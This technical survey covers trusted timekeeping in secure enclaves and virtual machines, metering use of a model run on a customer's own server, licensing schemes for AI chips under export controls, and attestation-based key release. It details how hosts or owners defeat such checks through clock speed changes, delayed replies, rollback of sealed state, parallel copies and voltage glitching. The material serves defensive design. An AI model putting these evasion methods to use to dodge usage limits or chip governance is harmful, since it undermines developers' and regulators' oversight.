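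Finally, the host can change the apparent speed of the processor's cycle counter, which software uses to measure short intervals. In an ordinary virtual machine, the guest's reading is roughly

ratio × raw count + offset,

and the hypervisor sets both the ratio and the offset, as Dadhania (2023), in *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests*, explains. Halving the ratio makes an hour look like 30 minutes. Changing the offset makes the clock jump. Newer SGX enclaves can read the counter without going through the operating system, but the host can still rewrite it whenever the enclave isn't running.

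### Clocks inside the machine

Early SGX had a time service that ran on the same management engine as its counters. It counted seconds from a random starting point, so it gave elapsed time but not the date. Anwar and Srivastava delayed each reply by a random time of up to one second and built up an error of several seconds. An attacker could use much longer delays.

*Securing Time in Untrusted Operating Systems with TimeSeal* (2019) describes a system that added finer timing to Intel SGX's trusted time service and kept the error to milliseconds under attack. But TimeSeal can't work without that service, which Intel withdrew along with SGX's monotonic counters.

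Confidential virtual machines have a better option in AMD's SecureTSC, which keeps the ratio and the offset in an encrypted page that the hypervisor can't change. The hypervisor still chooses the counter's frequency when it launches the guest, but *Not So Secure TSC* (Juffinger, Neela and Gruss) explains that the guest can request the values in use from AMD's security processor. It should do so, because a guest that assumes 2 GHz when the host has chosen 1 GHz would measure every hour as half an hour.

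Intel's TDX has an equivalent. If the host shifts the counter while the guest isn't running, the processor reports an error when the guest resumes (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025, *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*).

The raw count continues during a pause, so a guest that reads SecureTSC after resuming can tell how long it was paused. But the count resets when the physical machine restarts, and a reading saved on one machine is meaningless on another, so these counters measure elapsed time only within one run. The operator has to switch SecureTSC on at launch, so a verifier should check that it is active.

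A TPM chip has a clock with a resolution of one millisecond, and it can sign its readings. Hamidy, Philippaerts and Joosen (2023), in *T3E*, measured average times of 30 to 402 ms per signed reading, depending on the machine and the type of signature. Their system, T3E, uses each reading several times to avoid waiting for the chip. To stop the host from holding back new readings, it limits the number of uses to

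time between readings ÷ time per operation.

If the program takes a reading every 30 ms and each operation takes 1 ms, it can use each reading for at most 30 operations. If the host delays the next reading, the program stalls after those 30 operations, and its users notice. This works for a busy server, but Hamidy and colleagues acknowledge that it works less well under light use. If the metered model answered one question a minute, a limit of 30 would let the host keep it on the same reading for half an hour. Such a program should take a new reading for every question.

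The TPM's owner can also speed up or slow down its clock, by up to 32.5% according to Bettinger and colleagues. Under TPM 2.0 the owner can move the clock forward too, but the chip separately reports the time since it was last switched on, and no command sets that value. A virtual TPM offers less protection because it may take its time from the host.

### The error in a signed network time

The program has to ask a server for the date. It can send a nonce, which the server signs together with its current time *S* so that the host can't replay an old reply.

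The reply arrives after a round trip of length *R*. Let *d*₁ be the time from sending the request until the server reads its clock, and *d*₂ the time from then until the reply arrives, so *R* = *d*₁ + *d*₂. The correct time on arrival is *t* = *S* + *d*₂. The program can't measure *d*₂ by itself, but it knows that *d*₂ lies between 0 and *R*. Therefore

*S* ≤ *t* ≤ *S* + *R*.

If the program takes the midpoint, *S* + *R*/2, its error is (*d*₂ − *d*₁)/2, which is at most *R*/2 in magnitude. Ordinary network time protocols assume that the request and reply take equally long, which would make this error zero. A host that delays only the request or only the reply can push the error close to the limit.

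Roughtime is a public protocol for signed time. In *Triad* (2023), Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer measured an average round trip of about 143 ms to a Roughtime server. If the program assumes the server read its clock halfway through that round trip, the delay causes an error of at most about 72 ms. If the host holds the reply for ten minutes, the error could be as large as five minutes, but the program can detect the delay. It can reject any reply that takes longer than, say, two seconds and send another request. The host can still prevent the program from getting the time, but it can't make the program accept a badly wrong time.

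The calculation depends on measuring *R* correctly. If the host pauses an SGX enclave for an hour while the enclave waits for a reply, and turns back the cycle counter, the enclave may measure 143 ms and accept a time that is an hour old. The Triad paper therefore adds the time spent outside the enclave to its error bound. A guest with a protected counter would measure the full hour and reject the reply.

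The uncertainty grows after the reply arrives. Suppose the local counter may run too fast or too slow by a fraction ρ, and has measured an interval *m* since the reply. The correct time now lies between

*S* + *m*/(1 + ρ) and *S* + (*R* + *m*)/(1 − ρ),

plus or minus any error in the server's own clock. Network time software normally tolerates a ρ of 15 parts per million, which adds about 1.3 seconds of error a day. A program with such a counter could enforce a daily limit by asking the server only once a day.

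### Enclaves that check their clocks

SGX has no protected counter, so researchers have tried to make the ordinary one trustworthy. T-Lease, by Trach, Faqeh and colleagues (2021), relies on the host being able to change the counter only after interrupting the enclave. Before timing an interval, the enclave writes a zero into the memory where the processor saves the enclave's position during an interrupt. If the value is no longer zero afterwards, an interrupt has occurred and the enclave can't trust the interval.

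After an interrupt, the server that granted a lease does not count the lost time, so it treats the lease as lasting longer, which is safe. The program holding the lease has to renew it, because the lease may have expired during the interrupt. In tests, enclaves ran for only 15 ms on average between interrupts, or 650 ms with real-time priority, so holders renewed often.

The host can also change the counter's speed during an interrupt. T-Lease checks the speed by timing six requests to the processor's random number generator, which runs at a fixed rate. The timings vary so much that an attacker could slow the counter by about 40% or speed it up by about 45% and usually escape detection. If both clocks may be wrong by 45%, the server's lease must be longer than the holder's by a factor of

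(1 + 0.45)/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 2.64.

Trach and colleagues compromised on a factor of 2 in their experiments, so the tested settings didn't cover the worst case. T-Lease also depends on TSX, a feature Intel has since deprecated.

Triad reduces the number of requests to a distant time server by grouping three enclaves. After an interrupt, an enclave requests the time from the other two, and it contacts the server only if they have been interrupted too. In the original test, each clock's error averaged below 1 ms and reached at most 28 ms, but that test included no attacks.

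Bettinger and colleagues rebuilt Triad and attacked it. A Triad enclave measures its counter's speed by asking the time server to answer some requests immediately and others after one second, then comparing how many ticks each took. The host delayed only the one-second replies, by 100 ms. The enclave therefore counted 1.1 seconds' worth of ticks as one second and overestimated the counter's frequency by about 10%, so its clock lost 91 ms every second afterwards. When the host delayed only the immediate replies, the clock gained 113 ms per second.

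A Triad enclave that receives a later time from another enclave adopts it, so that its own clock never goes backwards. The fast clock therefore also pulled the clocks of the two honest machines forward after each interrupt. Even without an attack, the clocks drifted by 110 to 210 parts per million, about ten times the usual tolerance, because one second is too short for an accurate measurement.

The same group's replacement for Triad appears in *TriHaRd* (2025), by Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, which a 2026 networking conference accepted. It differs from Triad in these ways:

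- Each enclave measures its counter's speed over a long period, such as 100 seconds, so a short delay matters much less.
- Enclaves compare clocks but never copy a time from each other.
- An enclave must repeat the comparison after every interrupt, and at least every 1.5 seconds if none occurs. A host can't isolate it by leaving it undisturbed.
- In a group of 2*f* + 1 machines, an enclave may give out the time only if *f* others agree with its clock and the time server does too.

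Honest clocks stayed within 1 ms of the reference. In the strongest slowing attack that used single jumps of the counter and escaped detection, the attacked clock stayed within 130 µs but was available only 60% of the time. The experiments simulated the counter changes inside the enclave's own code, so an attack from outside the enclave still needs testing.

TriHaRd assumes that a hostile party controls at most *f* of the machines, so it suits a group of machines with different owners. It can't help the metered model if the customer runs every machine, and a single cloud company that runs them all could also defeat it.

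| Source of time | What it supplies | What the host can still do | Measured delay or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX time service (removed) | Elapsed time in seconds | Delay readings | Several seconds, with delays of up to 1 second |
| SecureTSC | Elapsed time until the machine restarts | Choose the frequency at launch | Up to 0.13 seconds between cores |
| TPM clock | Elapsed time while the chip has power | Delay readings and change the speed by up to 32.5% | 30–402 ms per signed reading |
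| Signed network time | Calendar time | Delay or block replies | About 72 ms at most, for a typical round trip |
| Triad | Calendar time | Speed up every clock in the group | 113 ms gained or 91 ms lost per second |
| TriHaRd | Calendar time | Shift its own clock slightly | Under 130 µs in the tested attack |

The simplest way for a confidential virtual machine with a network connection to tell the time is to combine signed network time with a protected counter. The server supplies the date, and the counter measures the round trip and the time elapsed since the reply.

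### A limit of 100 queries a day

Suppose the developer of the metered model sells 100 queries a day. A simple program saves the date and the number of queries used, and resets that number to zero when the system clock shows a new date. The customer can use 100 queries, move the clock forward a day and get another 100. Doing this ten times gives 1,100 queries in an afternoon. The program can't prevent this by refusing earlier dates, because the customer only moves the clock forward.

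Timing the day with the cycle counter is better, but if the clock runs at *k* times real speed, the customer gets 100 × *k* queries per real day. The attack on Triad would allow about 111 queries, and doubling the ratio of an unprotected counter would allow 200.

Rollback protection preserves the number of queries used across a restart, but the restarted program can't tell whether it was off for a minute or a day. If it assumes a day has passed, each restart gives the customer another 100 queries. If it assumes no time has passed, the limit holds, but a customer who switches the server off every night has to wait longer for the next allowance.

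An offline server with a physical TPM can use the cautious rule, which counts only the time that the chip reports while it is switched on. The owner could make the clock run 32.5% fast, so the program should wait for 24 × 1.325 = 31.8 hours on that clock before it refills the allowance, to ensure that at least 24 real hours have passed. With this margin, an honest customer gets only 100 queries every 31.8 hours, or about 75 a day.

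An online server can do better with a lease from the developer.

1. The program notes its protected counter and sends the developer's server a request with a nonce.
2. The server checks on its own clock that at least 24 hours have passed since it last issued a lease for this licence. It then signs a new lease number, the nonce and an allowance of 100 queries.
3. The program counts the lease from the moment it sent the request. A host that delays the reply only shortens the lease.
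4. The program subtracts each query from the allowance in its rollback-protected state before it runs the model. It stops when it reaches zero or when the lease ends.
5. After a restart, the program asks how much of the current lease remains. The server tells it, but doesn't issue another 100 queries until the 24 hours are over.

The lease must end before the server can issue the next one, even if the program's clock runs slow. If the clock may be wrong by a fraction ρ, a lease that measures *L* on that clock can last up to *L*/(1 − ρ) in real time. The developer therefore needs

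*L* ≤ (1 − ρ) × 24 hours.

If the clock's error is at most 1%, a lease of 23 hours and 45 minutes is short enough, because it lasts at most 23 hours and 59.4 minutes in real time. If the clock runs 1% fast, the lease ends about 29 minutes before the customer can get another. A more accurate clock shortens this gap.

The customer can never use two leases in the same period or save unused questions for later, but can still ask 100 questions just before one lease ends and 100 more when the next begins. To allow no more than 100 in *any* 24 hours, the program has to record when it answered each question and accept a new one only if it answered the question 100 places earlier at least 24 hours ago.

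### Acting on an expired lease

Suppose the program checks its lease, finds one minute left and starts to send an answer. The host pauses it before the answer leaves and resumes it the next day. The program continues from where it stopped and sends the answer, although its lease expired the day before. A perfect clock wouldn't prevent this, because the program read the clock before the pause. Checking again just before sending leaves less time for such a pause, but the host can still pause the program between the check and the send.

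T-Lease used TSX to stop an enclave that was interrupted after checking its lease from submitting output once the lease had expired. TSX cancels a group of memory writes if an interrupt arrives before they are complete, so the enclave checked the lease and submitted its output in one such group. The host could still delay the output after the enclave submitted it.

Alder, Scopelliti and colleagues (2023) rank trusted clocks by the guarantees they offer, and reserve the top rank for clocks that nobody can interrupt or delay. The Triad paper puts its own system one rank lower. With a clock of that lower rank, whoever receives the output also has to check the lease.

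Suppose two copies of a service write to a shared database. Copy A holds lease 7, and the host pauses it just before a write. The lease ends, and copy B gets lease 8 and changes the same record. When A resumes, its delayed write would replace B's newer value. The database can prevent this by recording the highest lease number it has received and rejecting any write with a lower one. This check depends only on the order of the leases, so the database doesn't need a clock.

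That check doesn't help if nobody has taken a later lease. The recipient then has to compare the lease's end time *E* with its own clock. If its clock reads *c* and may be wrong by up to δ, it should accept the message only if

*c* + δ < *E*.

This also rejects messages that were sent in time but arrived late, and the sender has to send them again under a new lease. The sender should sign the output together with the lease number, the end time and the recipient's nonce, so that the host can't attach an old output to a new lease.

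In the metered model, the recipient is the customer, who will accept a late answer. So the developer has to rely on the program to deduct each query from the allowance before running the model, and to check the lease again before the next query. A pause then gets the customer one late answer for each query already in progress, and the program has already deducted those queries.

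## Metering access to a model or an AI chip

The metered model resembles a proposal in *MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018), which describes how a company could sell access to an image classifier that runs in an enclave on the customer's own computer. The customer's pictures never leave the computer, and the company can still charge by the query.

The customer downloads the enclave's code and can inspect it. After checking the attestation, the company sends the model's secret weights and the number of queries the customer has paid for. The enclave seals both and can then run without contacting the company again. Before each classification, it compares its query counter with the number paid for, and it returns an error if the customer has none left. With VGG-16, a large image network, a classification took 1.1 seconds in the enclave and 0.7 seconds outside it. The smaller MobileNet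 took 0.43 seconds in the enclave, about twice as long as outside it.

### What MLCapsule's counter assumes

MLCapsule keeps its counter in the sealed state, and Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledge that SGX doesn't guarantee the freshness of that state. They suggest hardware counters or groups of machines as remedies and leave the choice to whoever deploys the system. Without a remedy, the customer can reset the counter whenever it reaches the threshold by restoring the first sealed file. A computer running MobileNet in the enclave around the clock could classify about 200,000 pictures a day, worth about $300 at the $1.50 per 1,000 image queries that Google charged at the time.

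Hanzlik and colleagues argue that a company can expel abusive customers because each enclave belongs to a known person and setting up a new one takes some effort. This applies only when setting up an enclave involves the company. A second copy of an enclave on the same computer can open the existing sealed file without the company knowing, and Hanzlik and colleagues don't discuss such parallel copies.

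The paper's security proof doesn't close either gap, because it shows only that the customer learns no more about the weights than someone who queries the model over the internet. The imaginary online service in the proof answers every query, so the result would still hold for a customer who made a million queries on a 1,000-query licence.

### A complete design for the metered model

The developer could instead charge by the token, the short piece of text that a language model reads or writes. The number of tokens reflects the cost of an answer better than the number of queries does, but it changes much faster. At 50 tokens a second, a program that updated its trusted storage for every token would use up 100,000 writes in 33 minutes. The program therefore has to reserve tokens in blocks, as it could with queries.

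The sealed file *F*ₙ contains the remaining balance, the number of the last purchase and the previous freshness tag, *h*ₙ₋₁. The server's TPM holds the current tag in a location that the chip updates only by extending it:

*h*ₙ = Hash(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ Hash(*F*ₙ)).

The enclave can compute the right-hand side from the file alone, so it can check any file against the TPM. The enclave then works as follows.

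1. At start-up, it opens the file and reads the TPM with a random challenge. It stops if there is no file or the tags don't match.
2. To reserve a block, it subtracts the block from the balance, seals a new file and has the host save it.
3. It extends the TPM location with the hash of the new file and reads back the result. It continues only if the result is the value it expected.
4. It answers questions and counts down the block in memory. If the block runs out in the middle of an answer, it reserves another before producing more text.
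5. At an orderly shutdown, it stops answering, adds the unused tokens back to the balance and repeats the save and the extension.

If a crash happens after the tag has moved, the customer loses the rest of the block and any unfinished answer. Asking again uses more tokens, so the model's arithmetic doesn't have to be repeatable.

As with blocks of queries, extra copies gain the customer nothing, although an older copy can finish a block it has already reserved. If the licence also forbids running two copies at once, the enclave should read the tag before each answer, so that the older copy stops at its next query. These frequent reads don't wear out the TPM's memory.

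An honest customer can lose their whole balance by accidentally starting two copies at once. If both copies pass the start-up check before either extends the tag, the second extension leaves the TPM with a value that no file matches. An ordinary lock file on the host prevents this accident. It adds no security, since a dishonest customer can delete it, but doing so would only destroy their own balance. The developer still needs a way to replace a balance after a hardware failure.

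New purchases need protection against replay, as spending does. The developer signs a message with the amount, the server's identity and a number that increases with each purchase. The enclave credits the purchase only if the number is higher than the one in its file, and it saves the new number and balance together.

### Choosing the size of a block

If the trusted storage lasts for *W* writes, each block contains *B* tokens and the model handles *r* tokens a second, the storage lasts for

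*W* × *B*/*r* seconds.

With *W* = 100,000, the cautious figure for a TPM, and *r* = 50, the choices look like this.

| Tokens in a block | Time between writes | Life of the storage | Most that a crash forfeits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 seconds | 33 minutes | 1 token |
| 1,000 | 20 seconds | 23 days | 20 seconds of work |
| 10,000 | 3.3 minutes | 231 days | 3.3 minutes of work |
| 100,000 | 33 minutes | 6.3 years | 33 minutes of work |

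A crash at a random moment loses the customer half a block on average. A server that runs all month handles about 130 million tokens, so if blocks are 100,000 tokens, one crash loses about 0.04% of the month's tokens. But a customer who bought only 200,000 tokens could lose half of them in one crash. The developer can avoid this by setting each block to 1% of the purchase. Each purchase then takes about 100 writes, and the storage lasts for about 1,000 purchases.

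A server that answers many users at once wears out its storage faster. At 5,000 tokens a second, it would use up the 100,000 writes in 23 days, even with 100,000-token blocks. It needs larger blocks or more durable storage, such as the replay-protected flash in many phones.

### Metering with a connection to the developer

The local design is complicated because the customer holds the balance. If the customer's server can go online, the developer can hold it instead. The enclave sends a request with a random nonce, and the developer's server subtracts a block of tokens from the balance and signs a grant for that nonce. The enclave keeps the nonce and the unused tokens only in memory, so it needs no TPM. The customer has no saved balance to restore, and a second copy of the enclave has to request its own block. With 1,000-token blocks, the enclave makes a request every 20 seconds, and the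 developer learns how much the customer uses but not what the customer asks.

Hanzlik and colleagues suggest a stricter alternative, in which the developer approves every query. The customer sends a hash of the query, the developer signs it, and the enclave answers only a query that matches the signed hash. Finding two queries with the same hash is infeasible, so each signature covers only one query. The hash hides most of the query's content, although the developer could guess a short query and check the guess against the hash. The customer can prevent that by adding a random number to the query before hashing it.

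The enclave stores nothing about past approvals, so the customer can submit an approved question again. This is harmless for an image classifier that always returns the same label. A language model whose output is partly random would give a new answer each time, unless the program derived its random numbers from the signed hash and its arithmetic was repeatable.

A developer could also let the model run freely and bill for its use afterwards, based on signed records. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a standard format for such records. After each answer, the program in the TEE signs a receipt containing hashes of the model, the question, the answer and the machine's attestation. A client who sends questions to somebody else's server can use the receipt as evidence of which attested program handled them.

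These receipts are a poor basis for billing a customer who runs the server. Each has a sequence number that resets whenever the program restarts. If the customer asks 100 questions, restarts the program and hands over only the first ten receipts, the numbers run from one to ten without a gap, so the developer can't tell that 90 are missing. Tsyrulnikov warns verifiers not to rely on the sequence number for freshness and doesn't treat a gap as a failure. The format also has no field for the token count.

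| Method | Contact with the developer | What old state or extra copies give the customer | Loss in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local balance and TPM | At each purchase | Nothing | Up to one block |
| Balance held by the developer | Once per block | Nothing | Up to one block |
| Signed permission | Every query | Repeats of a question already paid for | The unfinished answer, which the customer can request again |
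| Receipts | When the developer collects them | Unbilled queries | Any receipts not yet saved |

For an online server, the simplest choice is for the developer to hold the balance. This moves the rollback problem to the developer's database, which needs its own protection if it runs in someone else's cloud.

### A draft standard for limiting model extraction

Besides text, some customers receive the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or the internal numbers it computed while producing the answer. This information makes it easier to train an imitation of the model, so a developer may want to set a separate, tighter limit on it.

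*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026), an Internet-Draft published in September, proposes an architecture for metering access. In its example, a business partner may receive 100 responses with detailed probabilities. The system records how many it has released in a protected *extraction state*, which can be a counter, a quota or a list of permissions already used. When the partner asks for response 100, the model computes it inside the protected area. The system checks the recipient and the policy, moves the count from 99 to 100 and only then releases the response. It refuses the next request. If the partner restores a snapshot of the virtual machine that shows 20 releases, the protected count stays at 100.

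Das requires that restoring old software never bring back a spent permission, but lets the designer choose the mechanism. The system doesn't have to write to permanent storage for every token, because one permission can cover a whole response, a section of streamed text or a batch. Several AI chips can share one limit if each gets its own part of the allowance, so that no two chips can spend the same unit, which is the same technique as block reservation. If a system stops after reserving a permission but before confirming the release, Das requires only that it never assume the permission is unused. The metered model follows the strictest version of this rule by forfeiting the block.

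The architecture has two weaknesses that a designer would have to fix. First, the model computes each response before the system reserves the permission, so a hostile host could time the computation and stop the machine before any permission is reserved, as in the attack on ElephantDP. Second, if ordinary server software decides which outputs are sensitive, an attacker who controls that software can label every output as not sensitive. Das therefore wants that decision made inside the protected area.

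Das contrasts this approach with Tsyrulnikov's receipts. A customer can still get an answer if a receipt is missing, but shouldn't get one if a permission is missing. The two can be used together, with receipts recording the releases that the system allowed.

Neither draft is a standard. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, and submission doesn't imply endorsement. Das's draft is an individual submission that expires in March 2027, and the working group's document list, IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)*, already includes a later revision. Das has applied for patents on related ideas. The accompanying demonstration runs on Python and an ordinary database. It is not claimed to resist rollback, and it provides no evidence about the overhead on a real AI server.

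### Licences for AI chips

A meter can also limit the hardware instead of a particular model. In *offline licensing*, an AI chip works only while it has unused allowance on a licence from a regulator or the manufacturer. The main purpose is to enforce export controls by making smuggled chips stop working when their licences run out. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the American think tank CNAS, recommended periodically renewed licences of this kind for data centre chips. Like the customer with the metered model, the chip's owner is the potential attacker and has physical possession of the hardware.

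*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file containing a chip's device ID, a licence ID and a number of clock cycles. The chip uses it as follows.

1. When it starts, or when its allowance runs out, it looks for a licence with its own device ID, a valid signature and a licence ID higher than any it has used before.
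2. It records the licence ID in permanent memory.
3. It adds the clock cycles to its allowance, counts down while it works and stops at zero.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip records the licence as used before it starts work, so an owner who cuts the power only loses the rest of the allowance, as with a reserved block.

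If the chip records the licence ID in ordinary flash memory, the owner can roll back even a signed record and use the licence again. Petrie therefore prefers one-way fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. A chip with 100 spare fuses and a five-year life would need each licence to last at least 18 days.

If the chip has no suitable memory, it can generate a random request at each start and wait for the regulator to sign it. An old licence then fails because it was signed for a different request. This takes more communication, but the owner can't save up licences. With the stored-ID design, an owner could collect licences for months and keep using the chip after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators require proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more.

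### Counting use on the chip

A chip that keeps its allowance through a restart, or records its total lifetime use, needs a counter that can change far more often than fuses allow. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) discusses several ways to build one. The chip can count in working memory and copy the value to flash once an hour, and a capacitor can power a final copy if the electricity fails. At one write an hour, flash that endures 100,000 writes would last 11 years. But an owner who disabled the capacitor could cut the power every 59 minutes, before the hourly copy, and the chip would record almost none of its use.

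O'Gara and colleagues also mention rounding the counter up at each start, which needs no capacitor. Suppose the flash holds 5,000 units of use. At start-up, the chip writes 6,000 to flash and counts up from 5,000 in working memory. If the power fails at 5,200, the chip resumes from 6,000, so the owner loses 800 units. The chip must write 7,000 before the count passes 6,000. The stored value is then never less than actual use, even if the owner cuts the power deliberately.

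They suggest using fuses to count licence activations, which happen rarely. The chip must accept a licence only if its number is higher than the last one used, as Petrie's rule requires. O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that rejects any number lower than the last one used, which, read literally, would let the owner enter the latest licence repeatedly.

### Thousands of off-switches

If a single circuit checks a chip's licences, an owner with good equipment might attack it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small *security blocks* throughout the chip, each controlling a simple but essential function, such as routing data. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them.

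Each block's allowance is zero whenever the chip is switched on. The block generates a 128-bit random number, and the regulator signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, then reduces the allowance with each operation. The block saves nothing between restarts, so the owner has no old state to restore. An old licence would work only if a block generated the same random number again. Petrie puts the chance of that at about 10⁻²⁵, even after 36 trillion earlier licences.

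A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Petrie also proposes a variant without a random number generator, in case an attacker can influence the numbers. It combines a block's fixed ID with a counter made of antifuses, which are also one-way. Daily licences for five years would take about 2,000 antifuses per block. But writing them needs a high voltage from outside the block, which an attacker might be able to cut off.

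The main drawback is that every restart requires new licences for all the blocks. A data centre that loses power can't resume work until it has exchanged messages with the regulator. Petrie suggests planning for satellite links or couriers in case the network is down.

### Flexible guarantees

A clock-cycle meter treats all work alike. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEG, would let a chip enforce more detailed rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a separate guarantee processor that monitors the AI chip, inside an enclosure that reveals tampering or disables the chip when it detects it. One possible rule is that certain computations need an unexpired licence (*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, 2025). Enforcing an expiry date requires a clock that the owner can't set, and Petrie and Aarne list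 accurate timekeeping as a requirement.

Another scheme, given only in outline, would limit the total arithmetic used to train one model. An ordinary counter on each chip wouldn't be enough, because the owner could restart the chip or move the half-trained model to another chip. Instead, each chip would keep a log of the operations performed by every chip whose results it has used, and send this log along with its results. Restarting a chip would erase its memory and start a new log at zero.

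The owner could try to get around the limit by saving a half-trained model, restarting the chips and loading the model as if it were new data. The guarantee processor therefore accepts a large amount of outside data only if an auditor has vouched for it, or if an auditor or a public record shows that it existed some months earlier. This rule slows this form of rollback but doesn't prevent it. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations and the delay is three months, an owner would need about 30 months to reach 10²⁷ by restarting.

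### What developers have built

| Design | What stops reuse of a licence | Hardware it needs | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | A rising licence ID in fuses, or a new random request at each start | Signed firmware, a minimum firmware version and secure permanent memory | A design |
| On-chip counters | A count of activated licences | Flash with a capacitor, or fuses | Counters for other purposes |
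| Embedded off-switches | A new random number for each licence | Thousands of new circuits in each chip | A design |
| FlexHEG | Depends on the rule | A guarantee processor and a secure enclosure | A prototype that measures power use, as of 2025 |

Commercial licensing of chip features already exists. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor functions after the customer buys a licence. It shows that customers will accept the basic arrangement, but a broken licence has much less serious consequences there than it would for export controls.

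Firmware licensing could arrive soonest. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version would take six months. Nvidia's public documents indicate that the H100 checks its firmware's signature and version, but they don't include how much spare secure memory the chip has. FlexHEG built into new chips would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in advanced AI work, so they also consider adding parts to existing machines.

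The main doubt about all of these designs is whether they can withstand physical attacks. An attacker can load altered firmware and disturb the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature, so that the chip accepts the firmware. CNAS warned that commercial chips usually aren't designed to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware, and estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to provide adequate protection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also identifies a commercial obstacle, since strengthening security features inside an AI chip may delay or change the whole product. It therefore considers putting the verification equipment outside the chip, where engineers can design it for security alone.

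### What a correct count can't control

A meter limits how much output a customer receives, but not how the customer uses it. The customer can train a competing model on the answers, and Das acknowledges that known cases of such copying have mostly relied on ordinary text. At 50 tokens a second, the metered server would produce up to 1.6 billion tokens of paid-for training material a year. A smaller allowance slows the copying, but several customers can combine their answers.

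The developer can check queries for signs that a customer is trying to copy the model. Hanzlik and colleagues added such a check to MLCapsule, using a method called Prada. The enclave stores each query that differs enough from earlier ones. Ordinary use keeps adding to this collection, while the artificial queries used to copy a model mostly don't. With 3,000 stored queries, each check took about 35 ms for small images and 2.2 seconds for larger ones. A customer who wants to avoid detection can erase the evidence by restoring an old file, or divide it by running several copies of the enclave, so the enclave has to protect the query history as carefully as the balance.

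Chip licences have a similar limit, because a count of clock cycles doesn't show whether a chip is forecasting the weather or training a dangerous model. Petrie's 2024 design aims only to switch chips on or off. A regulator also can't recall an offline licence, so a chip that holds four of the sample licences can run for almost a month after the regulator decides to stop it.

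## Writing a key-release policy that survives restarts and copies

A meter for model access works only if the key to the model's weights never reaches a program that doesn't count usage. The developer therefore keeps the key on a *key server*. In *key release*, the server checks a TEE's attestation against the developer's policy before giving it the key. Most policies specify which program may receive the key and what it may run on. A metered model's policy must also limit how many copies of the program may hold the key and specify which saved state they may use.

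### One release, step by step

Suppose the encrypted weights are on the customer's disk and the enclave has just started.

1. The enclave generates a key pair and keeps the private key in memory.
2. The key server sends a nonce.
3. The enclave requests an attestation that covers the nonce and a hash of its public key.
4. A verifier checks the hardware's signature and produces a list of *claims*, such as the program's hash and the firmware version.
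5. The key server compares the claims with its policy.
6. If they match, the server *wraps* the weights' key, which means encrypting it under the enclave's public key. The host carries the result to the enclave.
7. The enclave unwraps the key and decrypts the weights.

| Part of the release | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The hardware signed after the server sent the nonce | When the program saved the data it has loaded |
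| Attestation | A genuine TEE runs this code and holds this public key | How many other TEEs run the same code |
| Policy check | The developer has approved this code and platform | Whether the program's saved state is the latest |
| Wrapping | Only the holder of the private key can open the reply | How many copies share the key later, if the program seals it |

The large cloud services follow the same pattern. On Microsoft Azure, an attestation service issues a signed token containing the claims and the public key. Key Vault then checks the token and wraps the key being released under that public key. AWS likewise encrypts its reply under the public key in the attestation document.

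Azure's attestation tokens are valid for eight hours, and the nonce in Microsoft's sample is empty. Key Vault compares claims with fixed values, so its policy can't check a nonce that changes every time. A host with the machine's account credentials could therefore replay a recorded token until it expires. The host can't decrypt the reply, but the original machine can, even if the attestation service would now refuse it a new token.

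The enclave should also create a new key pair at every start. If the private key survived a restart, for instance in a virtual TPM that saves its state, the host could replay an old reply from the key server and restart the program without contacting the server.

### How recent the evidence is

IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also known as RFC 9334, describes three ways to judge how recent an attestation is.

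With *timestamps*, the TEE signs the time along with its claims, and the verifier rejects anything older than a set limit. This needs no extra messages, but both sides need trustworthy, synchronised clocks.

With *nonces*, only the verifier needs a clock. The TEE's signature covers the nonce, so the TEE must have signed after the verifier sent it. This requires an extra round trip, and the verifier has to store each nonce until the response arrives.

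With *epoch identifiers*, a distributor regularly sends the same new value to all participants, and each TEE includes the latest one in its attestation. The verifier only has to store a few recent values, however many machines it checks. If a new value comes out every ten minutes and the verifier accepts the current and previous ones, it may accept an attestation up to 20 minutes old. An attacker who delays the values on their way to the verifier can make it accept even older attestations, and the IETF warns that detecting lost or reordered messages doesn't prevent such delays.

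Nonces suit key release best, because the enclave has to contact the key server anyway.

All three methods date the signature, and a program may have produced the values it signs much earlier. IETF describes a correction for this. Suppose the server sends a nonce at time *t*₁ and checks the answer at *t*₂, and the program reports that a value was already *a* seconds old when it signed. The program signed after *t*₁, so the value's age at the check is at most

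(*t*₂ − *t*₁) + *a*.

The key server has to trust the program to report *a* correctly. Even if *a* is correct, a value's age doesn't show whether a later value exists, so the server must still keep its own record of the latest state to detect a rollback.

### Sealing the key or asking again

After the first release, the enclave can seal the key and restart without help, or keep the key only in memory and request it again at every start.

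| Event | The enclave seals the key | The enclave asks at every start |
|---|---|---|
| The host restores old state | The program accepts it unless a counter prevents this | The program accepts it unless the server also supplies the current tag or balance |
| The host starts more copies | Every copy on that chip can open the key, and the developer doesn't find out | Each copy has to ask, and the server can refuse |
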